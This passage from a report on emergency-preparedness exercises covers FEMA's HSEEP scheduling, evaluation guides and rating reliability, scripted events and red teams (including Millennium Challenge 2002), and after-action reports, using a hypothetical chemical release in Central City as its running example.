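Oregon's main difficulty is that its agencies schedule few exercises for the later years of the plan. They expect to hold 65% of the exercises in 2026, 28% in 2027, 5% in 2028 and 2% in 2029. With a total of 300, that is about 195 exercises in the first year and six in the last. The plan nominally covers three years, but for most participants it is a calendar for the next 12 to 18 months. Oregon has already chosen public information and warning as the focus of a state-level exercise in 2029, but only 5% of the planned exercises deal with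 that subject. The department wants more of them so that participants can build up to a functional exercise.

Richmond's office of emergency management plans one citywide tabletop a year, and the city expects it to serve four of its five priorities: coordination, crisis communications, specific hazards and the roles of leaders. Recovery may be added. A tabletop with this many subjects is more likely to cover each one briefly than to become harder each year, as a progressive exercise would.

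### How a hazard gets onto the schedule

Most items on these schedules stem from a risk assessment, a past incident, an old corrective action or a funding rule. California's emergency agency, Cal OES, helps to host exercises that local governments request, according to its *Integrated Preparedness Plan 2026-2029* (2026). Local governments base these requests on gaps they found in after-action reports and real events. The state's three preparedness priorities (operational coordination, planning and community resilience) match those of a federal preparedness grant, although Cal OES also cites wildfires, floods and its own capability review to justify them.

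Grant requirements can also influence the choice of scenario. Richmond notes that a federal grant for urban areas requires recipients to spend 35% of their allocation on preventing terrorism through law enforcement. The city's planners are told to consider this requirement when they design annual exercises, because an active-attacker exercise can count toward it.

A scheduled event can also justify an exercise, even without a recent local attack, because everyone knows when the crowds will arrive. California's World Cup exercises, for example, simulated a chemical attack in Alameda County and an explosion in Inglewood.

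Planners can easily leave out a hazard that has none of these advantages, even after someone raises it. Participants in Richmond's workshop said the city lacked plans for specific hazards, such as cyberattacks. The city then listed eight plans to develop or finalize under that priority, including one for shootings and one for volunteers and donations, but none for a cyberattack. Washington assigns nine training courses but no exercises to cybersecurity. When its officials decide which requests to support, they ask whether an activity fills a gap the state has already ranked as a priority, matches federal grant priorities and fits work already under way. An exercise on an unfamiliar hazard would have difficulty meeting any of the three criteria.

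A hazard that has never affected the city usually needs a senior leader to put it on the schedule. Under FEMA's guidance, leaders set the exercise priorities and assessments only inform them, so a mayor who reads about a new danger can ask for an exercise the next day. FEMA's list of factors also goes beyond the usual evidence to include industry reports, national threats and "perceived" areas for improvement, which lets a participant raise such a hazard too.

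Agencies can also revise their schedules during regular reviews. The Alaska Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Management reviews its plan every year and calls the forecast "moldable as time, situations and events change". Hawaii's emergency management agency recorded changes to its priorities and schedule in January 2025, according to HIEMA's *Integrated Preparedness Plan (IPP)* (2026).

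A multi-year schedule can change a lot in a few months, as Indiana's did. In November 2025, the Indiana Department of Homeland Security's *Integrated Preparedness 2026-2028 Schedule* (2025) included a three-year state series on continuity and nothing on terrorism. By April 2026, the department had removed the continuity series and added four terrorism exercises. It had also removed a cybersecurity seminar or workshop planned for the south of the state in 2028. The south now has an exercise that year on "human-caused incidents", which may or may not include cyberattacks.

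These schedules are not too rigid for new hazards, but Indiana's revision shows only that a familiar hazard can move up quickly. Terrorism already had decades of plans, courses and grants behind it, so the revision doesn't show that an unprecedented hazard can get onto a schedule at all. Annual review helps only if someone brings new information to it, and leaders can use their discretion only on hazards they have heard of. The process can also be slow. In Washington, local workshops take place in January and February, but the state publishes its plan between September and December, so a county official who raises a hazard in January may wait most of a year to see it in the state plan.

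An AI system acting outside its developer's control is a good test of this. Indiana's two schedules and Washington's plan list no AI-related exercises. Oregon's plan doesn't name AI either, though the state keeps the details of individual exercises in an online dashboard. Richmond's participants did not include AI among their five threats. This is a small group of plans, and a schedule usually gives a topic without a scenario, so Indiana's full-scale cybersecurity exercise, due in the third quarter of 2026, could have featured an AI system without the calendar showing it.

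A leader who wanted to add the hazard might not have to drop anything already scheduled. Indiana hasn't chosen a topic for the state series that begins in 2029, and Richmond could use an AI scenario in its annual tabletop. The Indiana series would give planners time to write procedures and train people before a functional exercise. The Richmond tabletop could happen much sooner, but the players would probably arrive without a plan to test.

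## Objectives, capability targets and evaluation guides

After scheduling an exercise, planners have to decide what the players must achieve. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* gives a sample objective for Central City. City staff must receive word of a hazardous materials spill, write a public alert and send it through the city's notification system. They must do this within 15 minutes of the initial notification and follow the communications annex of the city's emergency plan.

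FEMA wants every objective to be SMART, which stands for specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The sample objective meets most of these criteria. It specifies the staff, the system and the plan, and an evaluator can time the 15 minutes. Whether it is achievable depends on how fast the staff already work. An objective such as "improve public warning" would be useless because officials could disagree about whether they had met it and have no way to settle the question.

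FEMA's sample objective omits how many people must receive the alert, so staff who reached only 40 phones in 14 minutes would meet it. The number belongs in a capability target, which planners set later.

### From a priority to a form

The planning team picks one or more of the senior leaders' priorities for the exercise, writes objectives that serve them, and matches the objectives with capabilities. It then identifies the capability targets and critical tasks and lists them on an Exercise Evaluation Guide (EEG), the form on which evaluators record what they see. In the table below, the objective is FEMA's and the other entries are illustrative.

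| Link | What Central City writes | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Coordinate the response to a chemical release without waiting for the county | Planners test whatever is easiest to stage |
| Objective | Send a public alert within 15 minutes of the initial notification | Evaluators don't know which activities to watch |
| Capability | Public information and warning | The city can't easily compare this alert with the one in last year's flood exercise |
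| Capability target | Within 15 minutes of the initial notification, alert the 8,000 people in the chemical's path | Nobody knows how many people the alert has to reach |
| Critical tasks | Confirm the report, map the area at risk, then write, approve and send the message | Evaluators know the alert was late but not which step delayed it |
| Evaluation guide | A form that lists the targets and tasks, with space for notes and ratings | Each evaluator records different things |

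A FEMA capability target has three parts: a critical task (the action required), an impact (the size of the requirement) and a timeframe. In the doctrine's example, responders must assess, contain and begin to clean up hazardous releases from a certain number of sites within a certain time. FEMA leaves both numbers blank for communities to fill in from their own risk assessments, as Central City did with its figure of 8,000.

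FEMA uses "critical task" to mean both one of the three parts of a target and any specific action needed to reach the target. A target usually contains one main action, such as sending the alert, and the guide lists the smaller steps toward it. Planners can find these steps in operations plans, standard procedures and professional standards. FEMA's *Developing Exercise Evaluation Guides* (2013) also refers them to earlier after-action reports and to the gaps identified in risk assessments. If Central City's last report listed the approval step as the cause of a late warning, that step should be on the next guide.

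### A completed guide

FEMA doesn't include a rating scale in the evaluation chapter of its 2020 doctrine. The scale is on the forms. FEMA's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2013) has four ratings, and the agency kept them in FEMA's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020), the template for reporting results. They are still in use, since Transportation Research Board's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026) has the same four:

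- P, performed without challenges. Players achieved the objective, followed the applicable plans and laws, did not disrupt other activities and did not add to the health or safety risks for the public or emergency workers.
- S, performed with some challenges. Players met all the conditions for a P, but evaluators saw ways to work more effectively or efficiently.
- M, performed with major challenges. Players achieved the objective but disrupted another activity, added to health or safety risks, or departed from a plan or law.
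- U, unable to be performed. Players did not achieve the objective.

An evaluator completing the guide for Central City's functional exercise might use the notification system's log. Staff put the system in test mode to avoid warning thousands of people about a fictional chemical, and the log lists the phones it would have contacted.

| Critical task | Impact | Timeframe | Observed result | Rating |
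|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map the area at risk | One release site | 5 minutes | 4 minutes, including a search for the right map | S |
| Send the alert in English | 8,000 phones | 15 minutes | 14 minutes, to 8,200 phones, without the approval that the annex requires | M |
| Send the alert in Spanish | 1,500 phones | 15 minutes | 16 minutes, to 1,600 phones | U |

The Spanish alert gets a U for missing its deadline by one minute, the same rating it would have received if staff had never sent it. The English alert reached everyone in time but gets an M because the duty officer didn't wait for approval. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to how much danger the public was in, and readers need the "observed result" column to interpret them.

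The M rating is particularly hard to interpret. Central City's plan puts the decontamination station in the parking lot where the chemical collects. A crew would get an M for following the plan, because that adds to the health risk, but also for setting up on higher ground, because that departs from the plan. Secure Community Network's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2024) adapts FEMA's definitions but leaves out health and safety, so by its wording the crew in the parking lot could earn the top rating.

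After rating each target, the evaluator gives the whole capability a final rating. FEMA tells evaluators to consider performance against all the targets but gives no formula for combining the ratings. One evaluator might give Central City an M for public information and warning because most people would have received the alert in time, while another might give it a U because the Spanish speakers would not have. Secure Community Network calls for an average of points, although its ratings key doesn't assign any. If a U were worth one point and a P four, Central City would average two points, an M. This average gives finding a map the same weight as warning 1,500 people.

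### How evaluators gather and compare evidence

Evaluators start with what they see and hear. FEMA's *Collecting Data Using Exercise Evaluation Guides* (2013) tells them to record the actual time players took, as well as whether players met the target. They should also note how players met or missed it, what decisions players made and on what information, what they requested, and what resources they used.

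Direct observation gives evaluators information in real time, but an exercise held in several places needs many evaluators. Documents, such as notification system logs, are more authoritative but take longer to review. Feedback forms are easy to hand out, but the answers vary in quality and evaluators have little chance to follow up. Interviews allow more depth if the players can find the time. Evaluators also learn from the "hotwash", a discussion among players immediately after the exercise, and from a separate debrief for controllers and evaluators.

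These sources sometimes conflict. In Central City, the duty officer remembers sending the English alert at 10:10, the evaluator beside her wrote 10:13, and the system's log shows 10:14. The evaluation team resolves such differences through event reconstruction, in which analysts combine the sources into a single account of who did what, when, where and how. They sensibly leave out why people acted as they did, since a team that has already settled on an explanation may pick the times that fit it.

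The team then compares this account with the plan. FEMA's first questions for evaluators are "What happened? What was supposed to happen based on current plans, policies, and procedures?" Evaluators next ask whether the difference had good, bad or neutral consequences, whether the plans support the tasks, and whether the players know the plans.

The duty officer was supposed to get approval from the city's public information officer, who was on the telephone with the hospital. She sent the alert without it. The result was good, because the alert would have missed its deadline if she had waited. Evaluators who stopped at the first two questions would probably recommend that the duty officer reread the annex, while those who continued might recommend that the city name a second person who can approve alerts. Root cause analysis, the search for the most basic reason something went wrong, begins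 with comparisons like this one.

Analysts can also compare exercises, which FEMA calls trend analysis. If staff skip or delay the approval in three exercises in a row, with different people on duty each time, the procedure is more likely to be at fault than any one employee. This comparison works only if evaluators recorded the same step each time, which is a good reason to keep the critical tasks fairly stable from one guide to the next.

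Evaluators have less to measure in a discussion-based exercise. At a tabletop, the duty officer might say that an alert takes ten minutes, and the note taker can record only her estimate. The estimate is still useful, particularly if the public information officer disagrees and says it takes half an hour.

### Would two evaluators agree?

Suppose a second evaluator watched the Spanish alert. The first evaluator started the clock when a resident called to report the leak, and the second started it two minutes later, when the dispatcher told the duty officer. Both moments fit the words "initial notification" in FEMA's sample objective. By the second evaluator's clock, staff sent the alert in 14 minutes and met the target.

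Planners can prevent that disagreement by defining when the clock starts. The boundary between P and S is harder to define because almost any performance leaves room for improvement. A strict evaluator might never give a P, while a generous one might give it to everyone who finished on time.

A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. Imagine that two evaluators rate 20 targets, that each gives 16 an S and four an M, and that they agree on 16 of the 20. Their agreement is 80%. But two people who handed out the same ratings at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

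(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these evaluators agree much less than the 80% suggests.

*Providing telenursing care for victims* used kappa to compare two evaluators' independent checklist assessments of six tabletop drills at teaching hospitals. The design is right for the question, although six drills is a small sample. Central City could easily copy it by giving two evaluators the same guide and keeping them apart until both had finished.

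Agreement between evaluators is easier to study for individual medical skills than for HSEEP exercises. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) studied 144 residents and 12 raters at the end of a two-week emergency course. Eight raters reassessed 22 of the residents from video recordings. Video lets several people judge the same performance, so any disagreement comes from their judgment rather than from where they stood. In *Validation of an evaluation instrument for responders in tactical casualty care simulations* (Usero-Pérez, Jiménez-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020), three experts scored each simulation by 36 nursing participants. Each scoring sheet had seven or eight items and covered a single procedure, such as applying a tourniquet. An HSEEP evaluator may have to choose one letter rating for several organizations that work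 in different buildings for hours, so good agreement on tourniquet scores would be little evidence that evaluators agree on that rating.

Skryabina and colleagues developed a questionnaire for people who had taken part in health emergency exercises. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to related questions rise and fall together, for 97 participants in discussion-based exercises and 238 in operations-based ones. It ranged from 0.672 to 0.940, which they considered good. However, when 27 people completed the questionnaire twice, agreement between their first and second answers was mixed. Neither result shows whether two observers would give the players the same rating.

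*Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises design* reports tests of a tool for judging how well planners had designed an exercise. The tool's alpha was 0.89. The study measured stability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which approaches 1 as repeated scores become more alike. The paper gives this coefficient as 0.90 in the text and 0.72 in a table. The difference matters because the paper also reports that every question scored above 0.75, which is higher than the table's figure.

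None of these studies tests FEMA's four ratings. Until someone does, a city should trust the times and counts on an evaluation guide more than the letter ratings, because a second person can check a time against a log. Where a rating depends on judgment, the city could pay for a second evaluator.

### What a met target shows

Even if every evaluator agreed on the rating, it would be only as informative as the target. Suppose the wind on the day of the exercise would carry the chemical to a school in ten minutes. Staff who alert the school in 14 minutes, with the proper approval, meet the target and can earn a P, even though the children would already have been breathing the chemical for four minutes. The timeframe is wrong because the city took it from its communications annex and never checked it against the wind speed.

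Central City sets its own target, and it may also run the exercise and choose the evaluators. The target can end up too easy even if everyone is honest, because FEMA wants objectives to be achievable and planners looking for a number in old plans and reports will tend to choose one the staff can already meet. A very hard target isn't much better, because every result is then a U and the city can't tell whether it is improving.

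Some guides set no numerical targets. One hazardous-materials *Exercise Evaluation Guide*, built on FEMA's 2013 form, includes the tasks "Demonstrate the ability to identify the product(s)" and finding the source of the leak. It sets no time limit for either, so a crew that took three hours to identify the chemical could pass.

An easy target also distorts comparisons. In its 2020 report template, FEMA describes pairing objectives with capabilities as a consistent basis for evaluation across exercises, suited to preparedness reporting and trend analysis. But a P looks the same whether a city allows itself 45 minutes or 15. Comparing one city's results over time has the same problem. If Central City extends its deadline to 20 minutes next year, the Spanish alert could go from a U to a P even if the staff took three minutes longer than before.

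Planners could reduce the problem by deriving the timeframe from the hazard, keeping it fixed across a series of exercises, and printing the observed time next to the rating. FEMA once offered ready-made guides for particular capabilities, such as emergency support for animal health, which helped organizations look for the same things. But a common guide may set a deadline that is sensible for a dense city and impossible for a rural county.

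To learn whether good ratings predict a good response, researchers would have to compare the ratings with something outside the exercise, ideally the same organization's performance in a real emergency. Such comparisons are uncommon. *Instruments for the assessment of disaster management among healthcare professionals*, a review of assessment tools, concludes that most have limited evidence of validity and reliability. Their developers usually asked experts whether the questions covered the right subjects, or checked that the answers were consistent with one another, but seldom examined whether scores matched any other measure.

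Two other reviews are similarly discouraging. *Hospital disaster preparedness tools* (2015) found weaknesses in the existing hospital tools and called for valid and reliable ones. *Instruments for disaster preparedness evaluation* (2022) found little consensus on what preparedness is or how to measure it, and noted that many instruments seem to have had little use in the field. An official who treats a P rating as proof of readiness therefore has little research to rely on. The reviews don't prove that FEMA's guides are inaccurate, because they cover many kinds of surveys and checklists.

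### The case for exercises as practice

People who run exercises can reply that this asks too much of a rating, because an exercise is mainly a chance to practice. The duty officer learned that the approval step can fail, regardless of whether the evaluator wrote an S or an M. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* combines the two positions. It says there is "no doubt" that simulation exercises are excellent for improving disaster planning and response, but it also calls for more rigorous evaluation and more standardized methods.

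In *Improving the HSEEP Templates*, Riecker wants reports to connect each recommendation to the observation and analysis behind it. He also welcomes changes to FEMA's templates, which are optional, as long as their intent and general organization stay the same. For his purposes, a paragraph on why the duty officer skipped the approval is more useful than the letter rating beside it. FEMA's rules for evaluators also fit this view. They watch in a "non-attribution environment", where they don't tie mistakes to named people.

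This is a good reason to hold exercises, and it justifies most of what evaluators write in the notes column. Measurement is still necessary because people can be wrong about what they have learned, as the earlier study of emergency medicine residents suggests.

The reply also doesn't help once the ratings reach people who weren't in the room. FEMA's report template puts a table of ratings before the strengths and areas for improvement, so a mayor in a hurry will see one letter for public warning and may never learn that the Spanish alert missed its deadline by a minute.

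## Scripted events and opponents who adapt

An evaluator can rate a public alert only if an event in the exercise prompts staff to send one. In an operations-based exercise, controllers introduce these events using the Master Scenario Events List (MSEL), a timeline of scripted events and the actions planners expect from players. Controllers, evaluators and simulators receive the list, but players don't, because they would then know the events in advance.

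### How the list works

*Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* divides the entries in the master scenario events list into three types. An inject is an event that the control staff introduce to a player, such as a call from a resident who smells something odd. An expected action is something planners think a player will do, listed so that controllers and evaluators know when to look for it. Controllers use a contingency inject only if a key expected action doesn't happen, to give the player another chance to meet the objective.

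FEMA wants each entry in the list to include a number, a scenario time, the type of event, the means of delivery, the sender, the intended player, the message, the expected response and the exercise objective. Controllers and evaluators use a final notes field to compare what happened with the list. In the short format, each event is one row of a spreadsheet. The long format adds scripted lines for actors and simulators. Planners from the participating organizations usually build the list together, and FEMA tells them to base the times on advice from experts.

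During the exercise, controllers in the simulation cell deliver injects by telephone, radio or email. The MSEL manager makes sure injects go out accurately and on time, and decides whether to release a contingency inject. A ground truth advisor keeps the facts of the scenario consistent. If the MSEL has the wind blowing from the west and a controller playing the weather service says east, the advisor should step in before the players map the wrong neighborhoods. FEMA's table of documents lists all participants as recipients of the ground truth, but a careful planner would withhold any part that the players are supposed to discover.

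### Five entries for the chemical release

Central City's functional exercise might include the entries below. The city still wants to send its alert within 15 minutes of the initial notification, which the planners have now defined as event 1. The table omits the objective and notes fields.

| Event | Time | Type | Delivery | Message | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | Inject | Telephone, resident to duty officer | "There's a tank leaking and my eyes are stinging." | Confirm the report and begin the alert |
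| 2 | 10:05 | Expected action | None | None | Duty officer finishes mapping the area at risk |
| 3 | 10:15 | Expected action | None | None | Public information officer approves the alert, and duty officer sends it in English and Spanish |
| 4 | 10:18 | Contingency inject, only if event 3 hasn't happened | Telephone, school principal to duty officer | "We can smell something. Do I keep the children inside?" | Send the alert |
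| 5 | 10:25 | Inject | Radio, decontamination crew to emergency room | "Twelve patients are on their way to you." | Confirm on the shared channel and prepare to receive them |

Suppose everyone acts as expected. The duty officer finishes the map at 10:04, gets approval and sends both alerts at 10:12, ahead of the listed time. FEMA tells controllers to note the time in such cases without interrupting play. The MSEL manager never releases event 4. At 10:25 the simulated crew radios the emergency room, and a nurse confirms that it can take 12 patients.

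Now suppose the public information officer is on the phone with the hospital, and the duty officer waits for approval. The deadline passes at 10:15. At 10:18 the manager releases event 4, and a controller playing the principal asks about the children. The duty officer hangs up, walks across the room, gets the approval and sends the alerts at 10:24. Event 5 follows a minute later, on schedule.

The staff missed their deadline by nine minutes and might have missed it by much more without the call. But an evaluator who saw only the second half could write that the staff sent an alert within six minutes of hearing from a school. FEMA's four performance ratings don't distinguish between players who acted on their own and players who needed a prompt. Unless someone records the prompt, the after-action report may give the staff full credit for an alert they sent after the controllers prompted them.

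The evaluator can record it in the notes field: "10:15, no alert. 10:18, event 4 released. 10:24, alert sent." The evaluator should rate the target on what had happened by 10:15, which makes it a U, and treat the rest as practice. The practice was still useful, because without event 4 the duty officer might have waited much longer, and the city would have learned nothing about whether the Spanish version worked.

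Players can also depart from the list by doing something better. The duty officer might telephone the school at 10:06 and tell the principal to bring the children indoors. That call isn't on the list, so the controller who answers has to improvise. If the alert is then late, event 4 no longer makes sense, because the principal already knows what to do. A controller who reads out the scripted question anyway will teach the duty officer that her call made no difference.

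### For and against a script

FEMA writes that the list "ensures necessary events happen so that all objectives are met". This probably means that every objective gets tested, not that players are certain to meet it, since an exercise with guaranteed success couldn't reveal a fault. For example, nurses who have given up a morning to practice receiving contaminated patients should get some patients, even if the players running the response forget to send them.

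Scripts also make exercises safer and cheaper. In a full-scale exercise, controllers who know that an ambulance will leave the tank at 10:40 can keep volunteers off the road, and the city can hire the site for one day instead of three. Reusing a script also makes exercises easier to compare. If the city uses the same five entries next year and the alert goes out faster, the cause is probably a change in the staff or the procedure.

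A script is limited to what its writers thought of. Central City's list would have the crew decontaminate patients in the riverside parking lot, and a controller might send back a crew that went to higher ground. FEMA describes the list as a way to keep activity in a functional exercise "within predefined boundaries", and in this case those boundaries would keep the exercise from exposing the error.

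A script also prevents players from seeing the consequences of their actions. In both versions of the chemical release, 12 patients arrive at 10:25. If staff delayed the alert by 12 minutes in a real release, there would probably be more patients.

For an accidental leak, planners can reduce this problem with a model of how the chemical spreads, because there is no human adversary who watches the responders and changes plans in response.

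### Opponents with choices of their own

In free play, participants decide what to do and the outcome depends on their decisions. A red team plays the adversary and tries to defeat the other players, but it doesn't always have free play. A Slate article on military war games reports that officers on both sides of many games must carry out certain attacks and responses, and that fewer games are free play.

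FEMA's doctrine allows for free play in games, where umpires can decide the consequences as play proceeds and nobody has to recall real fire engines when play takes an unexpected turn.

Central City could treat its leak as sabotage and have a police detective play the saboteur. The detective might notice that the city has committed its only hazardous-materials crew and phone in a false report of a second leak across town. A controller could deliver the same report as an inject, but at a time chosen weeks earlier. The detective can wait until the report would do the most damage, and the city learns whether its staff check a report before moving the crew.

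An umpire still has to decide whether the opponent's trick works, and a poor umpire can make a game as misleading as a poor script can. Two runs of the same game will also differ, which makes them harder to compare. The most awkward possibility is that the opponent wins almost immediately, while hundreds of people are waiting to practice what comes next. This happened to the US military in a very large exercise in 2002.

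### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge was a war game required by Congress. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, more than 13,500 service members took part at 25 locations in the game, which combined live operations with computer simulation. The command wanted to assess "Rapid Decisive Operations", its concept for fighting a war in that decade. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) puts the cost at $250 million. The American side was Blue and the enemy was Red. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) identifies the setting as Iran, though the regime apparently behaved more like Iraq's.

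Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red's forces. He set out his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Defense Department partly declassified in 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked for it.

Van Riper's character concluded that he had to strike first after he received a Blue declaration with a deadline of July 27 and saw a second group of amphibious ships pass through the straits that morning. On July 26 he had rehearsed over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and had seen no reaction from Blue. He knew Blue could intercept his communications, so he sent sensitive messages by courier, and his control towers used flashing lights instead of radio. He then attacked with ships, aircraft and missiles together. "We looked for their weakness and put our strength against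 it," Van Riper later said in an article carried by The Spokesman-Review. According to the National Security Archive, an enemy using commercial ships and other unconventional means defeated the simulated battle group in ten minutes.

A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare assessed the damage and concluded that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships. The control group ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of either type. Van Riper writes that the group based its figure on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

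A fault in the simulation prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from the air, so the naval officer recounted the losses without any hits by air-launched missiles. Only the cruiser Antietam came off the list, so the fault doesn't explain the defeat. The fleet's starting position may explain some of it. Organizers had let Blue's ships enter the Gulf before the exercise began and had barred Red from laying mines or attacking the ships on the way. Van Riper counts this as a restriction on Red, but it may also have put the fleet within easy reach of his missiles.

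After the attack, the controllers gradually took over Red. Van Riper records the reasons they gave:

| What Red wanted to do | What the controllers decided | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down a Blue transport aircraft, as an event on the MSEL | They refused | The computer processing Blue's deployment had limited memory, and they couldn't stop or change the run |
| Attack at night | They barred Red from starting significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | They had too few staff to run the simulation around the clock |
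| Use chemical weapons against an invasion | They refused twice | It didn't suit the Red commander's character, and later, Blue's response would have required information too secret for the exercise |
| Keep control of its own forces after July 29 | The exercise director gave orders to Red's units, including orders to switch on radars that Blue could then strike | Blue hadn't created the conditions for landings that had to match live events |
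| Defend four disputed islands | They had Red script a surrender on two | Blue couldn't assemble a favorable force against all four |

Blue also had trouble finding Red's commander in the simulation. From August 5, the controllers scripted his location every day until Blue's special forces reached him on August 9, as planned.

General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, defended these decisions at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said that the opposing force was freethinking but "not unconstrained", and that no exercise could be free of constraints. Troops and equipment were available only briefly because the services needed them for real operations, and live forces are much harder to reset than icons on a screen. He also stressed that Millennium Challenge was primarily an experiment. According to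 Nextgov (2002), General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also distinguished experiments, which people can tinker with to see what results, from exercises, which are more like free play.

Kernan's point about live troops is convincing, since it would have been absurd to send thousands of people home because a simulated fleet had sunk. The argument that an experimenter may change the conditions is weaker, because the result then applies only to the changed conditions. The command was testing, among other things, whether Blue could anticipate an adversary's reactions, but from July 29 the controllers were deciding those reactions.

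Van Riper's written complaint is more measured than the story of a rigged game. He graded each restriction by how much it would distort an assessment of the concepts, from minimal to very significant. He thought biased news reports within the game mattered little, but the loss of an adaptive enemy mattered a great deal. He accepted that the event might have helped as training but denied that it had tested the concepts, and he found it hard to see how any scripted event could do so.

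His account is limited because he saw the game only from Red's side. He criticizes Blue for making almost no attempt at propaganda or persuasion, but control staff told him afterward that Blue had made many attempts, none of which had reached him.

The two generals also agreed on more than their public argument implied. Kernan recommended only two of the four main concepts. He held back "effects-based operations", which combine military force with diplomatic and other pressure, and "operational net assessment", a broad analysis of the adversary as a system. Van Riper said he could not see the benefits of either. Kernan was more enthusiastic about a communications system that let Blue's commander stay in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders from an aircraft. Scripting the enemy's moves doesn't undermine that finding much, because the equipment has to work whether or not they are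 scripted.

Later judgments are divided. Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, reported in *Millennium Challenge 2002* that the command considered the event successful enough to put some recommendations into effect immediately. Zenko (2015) calls it a "corrupted military exercise" in the subtitle of *Millennium Challenge*. That seems too harsh for the decision to bring back the ships, which served the same purpose as the principal's call in Central City. It is a fairer description of the later scripting, if anyone presents the outcome as a victory over a thinking enemy. The controllers could have recorded the first battle as a loss, closed that part of the assessment, and then restored the fleet so that the troops could practice their landings.

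### A red team on real networks

Free play suits computer networks better than naval warfare, because a red team can attack real networks without destroying them. In the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver 97, a National Security Agency team played hostile hackers and broke into Defense Department networks with widely available tools. The department set up a joint task force for computer network defense the following year. The National Security Archive, which has published declassified records of the exercise, traces today's Cyber Command back to that task force through several reorganizations.

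A scripted exercise could not have produced the main finding, because controllers who announced that hackers were inside the network would have been assuming what the red team set out to test. But the finding applies only to one team and the networks of 1997. If the team had failed, the department could not have concluded that its networks were safe, since a better team might have succeeded.

### Language models as scriptwriters and opponents

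Writing injects and playing adversaries take skilled people's time, so planners may be tempted to give the work to a language model, an AI program that generates text. For Central City, a model could draft 40 different calls from worried residents and answer as the principal when the duty officer phones unexpectedly.

The ground truth advisor would have to check the model's output, because language models sometimes invent details. If a simulated caller mentioned a second leaking tank that isn't in the scenario, the staff might send their only crew to it, and the evaluators might blame them for a mistake that began in the simulation cell. Reading 40 drafts before the exercise is easy enough, but checking live replies is much harder, and a controller who has to approve every sentence may find it quicker to play the principal.

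A model is also harder to judge as an opponent than as a scriptwriter. The detective is useful because he notices what the players have neglected. A model might do that too, or it might produce a conventional saboteur whom the planners could have scripted themselves, and the dialogue could be fluent in either case.

A better test would have similar groups of players face either a human red team or a model, under the same rules and with umpires who don't know which opponent the players are facing. Researchers could then count the faults in the city's plan that each opponent exposed. They would need to repeat the game several times, since a model may respond differently to the same moves. They should also keep the game off the city's real telephone and alert systems, so that a message meant for the players can't reach the public.

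## After-action reports and improvement plans

After an exercise, but before anyone starts to fix a fault, several people decide how to describe it, how much it matters and who should correct it. Each of them can sharpen or weaken the description.

Suppose Central City has held its full-scale exercise. As in the tabletop, the public health director is on a plane when someone has to decide whether people near the leak should leave or stay indoors. Firefighters tell the volunteers playing the residents of one street to stay indoors. Ten minutes later, police officers tell the same volunteers to leave. One evaluator is with the firefighters and another is with the police, so neither notices the contradiction.

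### From the hotwash to the improvement plan

Players first discuss the exercise at the hotwash. In *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, FEMA asks for an experienced facilitator who keeps the discussion constructive. After an evacuation exercise, a police officer might mention that residents seemed reluctant to leave. She might also keep quiet because the fire chief is sitting across from her, and the facilitator then has to decide whether to press her. Controllers and evaluators hold their debrief next, and each describes the area they watched. Two evaluators might compare notes there and discover that the residents heard opposite instructions.

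The evaluation team writes the draft report. FEMA wants each observation to state the issue directly, summarize the analysis and give the impact. It also advises the team to focus on issues that are critical to the mission or part of a trend. That advice is sensible, since no city will fix 60 faults at once, but it also lets the team drop a finding before anyone else has read it. The doctrine sets no standard length or deadline for the report, so the planning team chooses both based on what senior leaders expect.

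The exercise director sends the draft to the participating organizations, whose senior leaders or their designees "review and confirm" the observations. Findings are probably most likely to be softened at this stage, because leaders such as the fire and police chiefs are reading criticism of their own departments. "Firefighters and police gave residents opposite instructions" could become "Agencies should continue to improve coordination", which could apply to any city. FEMA doesn't ask anyone to record changes between the draft and the final version.

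The organizations then hold an after-action meeting to seek consensus on the findings, the corrective actions, the deadlines and the people responsible. A reluctant department can hold out for weaker wording, but a police chief who has agreed to a deadline is more likely to meet it than one who received it by email. The agreed actions form the improvement plan, which may be an appendix to the report. Each organization then carries out its own share and keeps its own leaders informed, so nobody outside the police department, for example, may check its work.

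Proposed improvements can weaken before they become actions. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* compared the remedies that staff at Kuopio University Hospital in Finland proposed between 2017 and 2021 with the actions the hospital later documented. Of the 253 proposals classed as strong, only 25 (9.9%) led to strong actions, while 35 led to medium ones and 98 to weak ones. The hospital documented no action for 44 and only a vague one for 51. Some of the strong proposals may have been impractical, and a hospital's error reports differ from an exercise report that several agencies have to approve. Still, the study suggests that an organization should keep the original proposal next to the final action, so that readers can see what it gave up.

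### Looking for the root cause

Before the evaluation team recommends anything, it should ask why the residents heard two instructions. In a root cause analysis, each answer becomes the next thing to explain. Central City's might run like this:

1. The residents heard two instructions because the fire and police commanders each gave their own.
2. The commanders did that because neither had received a decision from the public health director.
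3. Nobody decided in her place because the procedure doesn't name a deputy.
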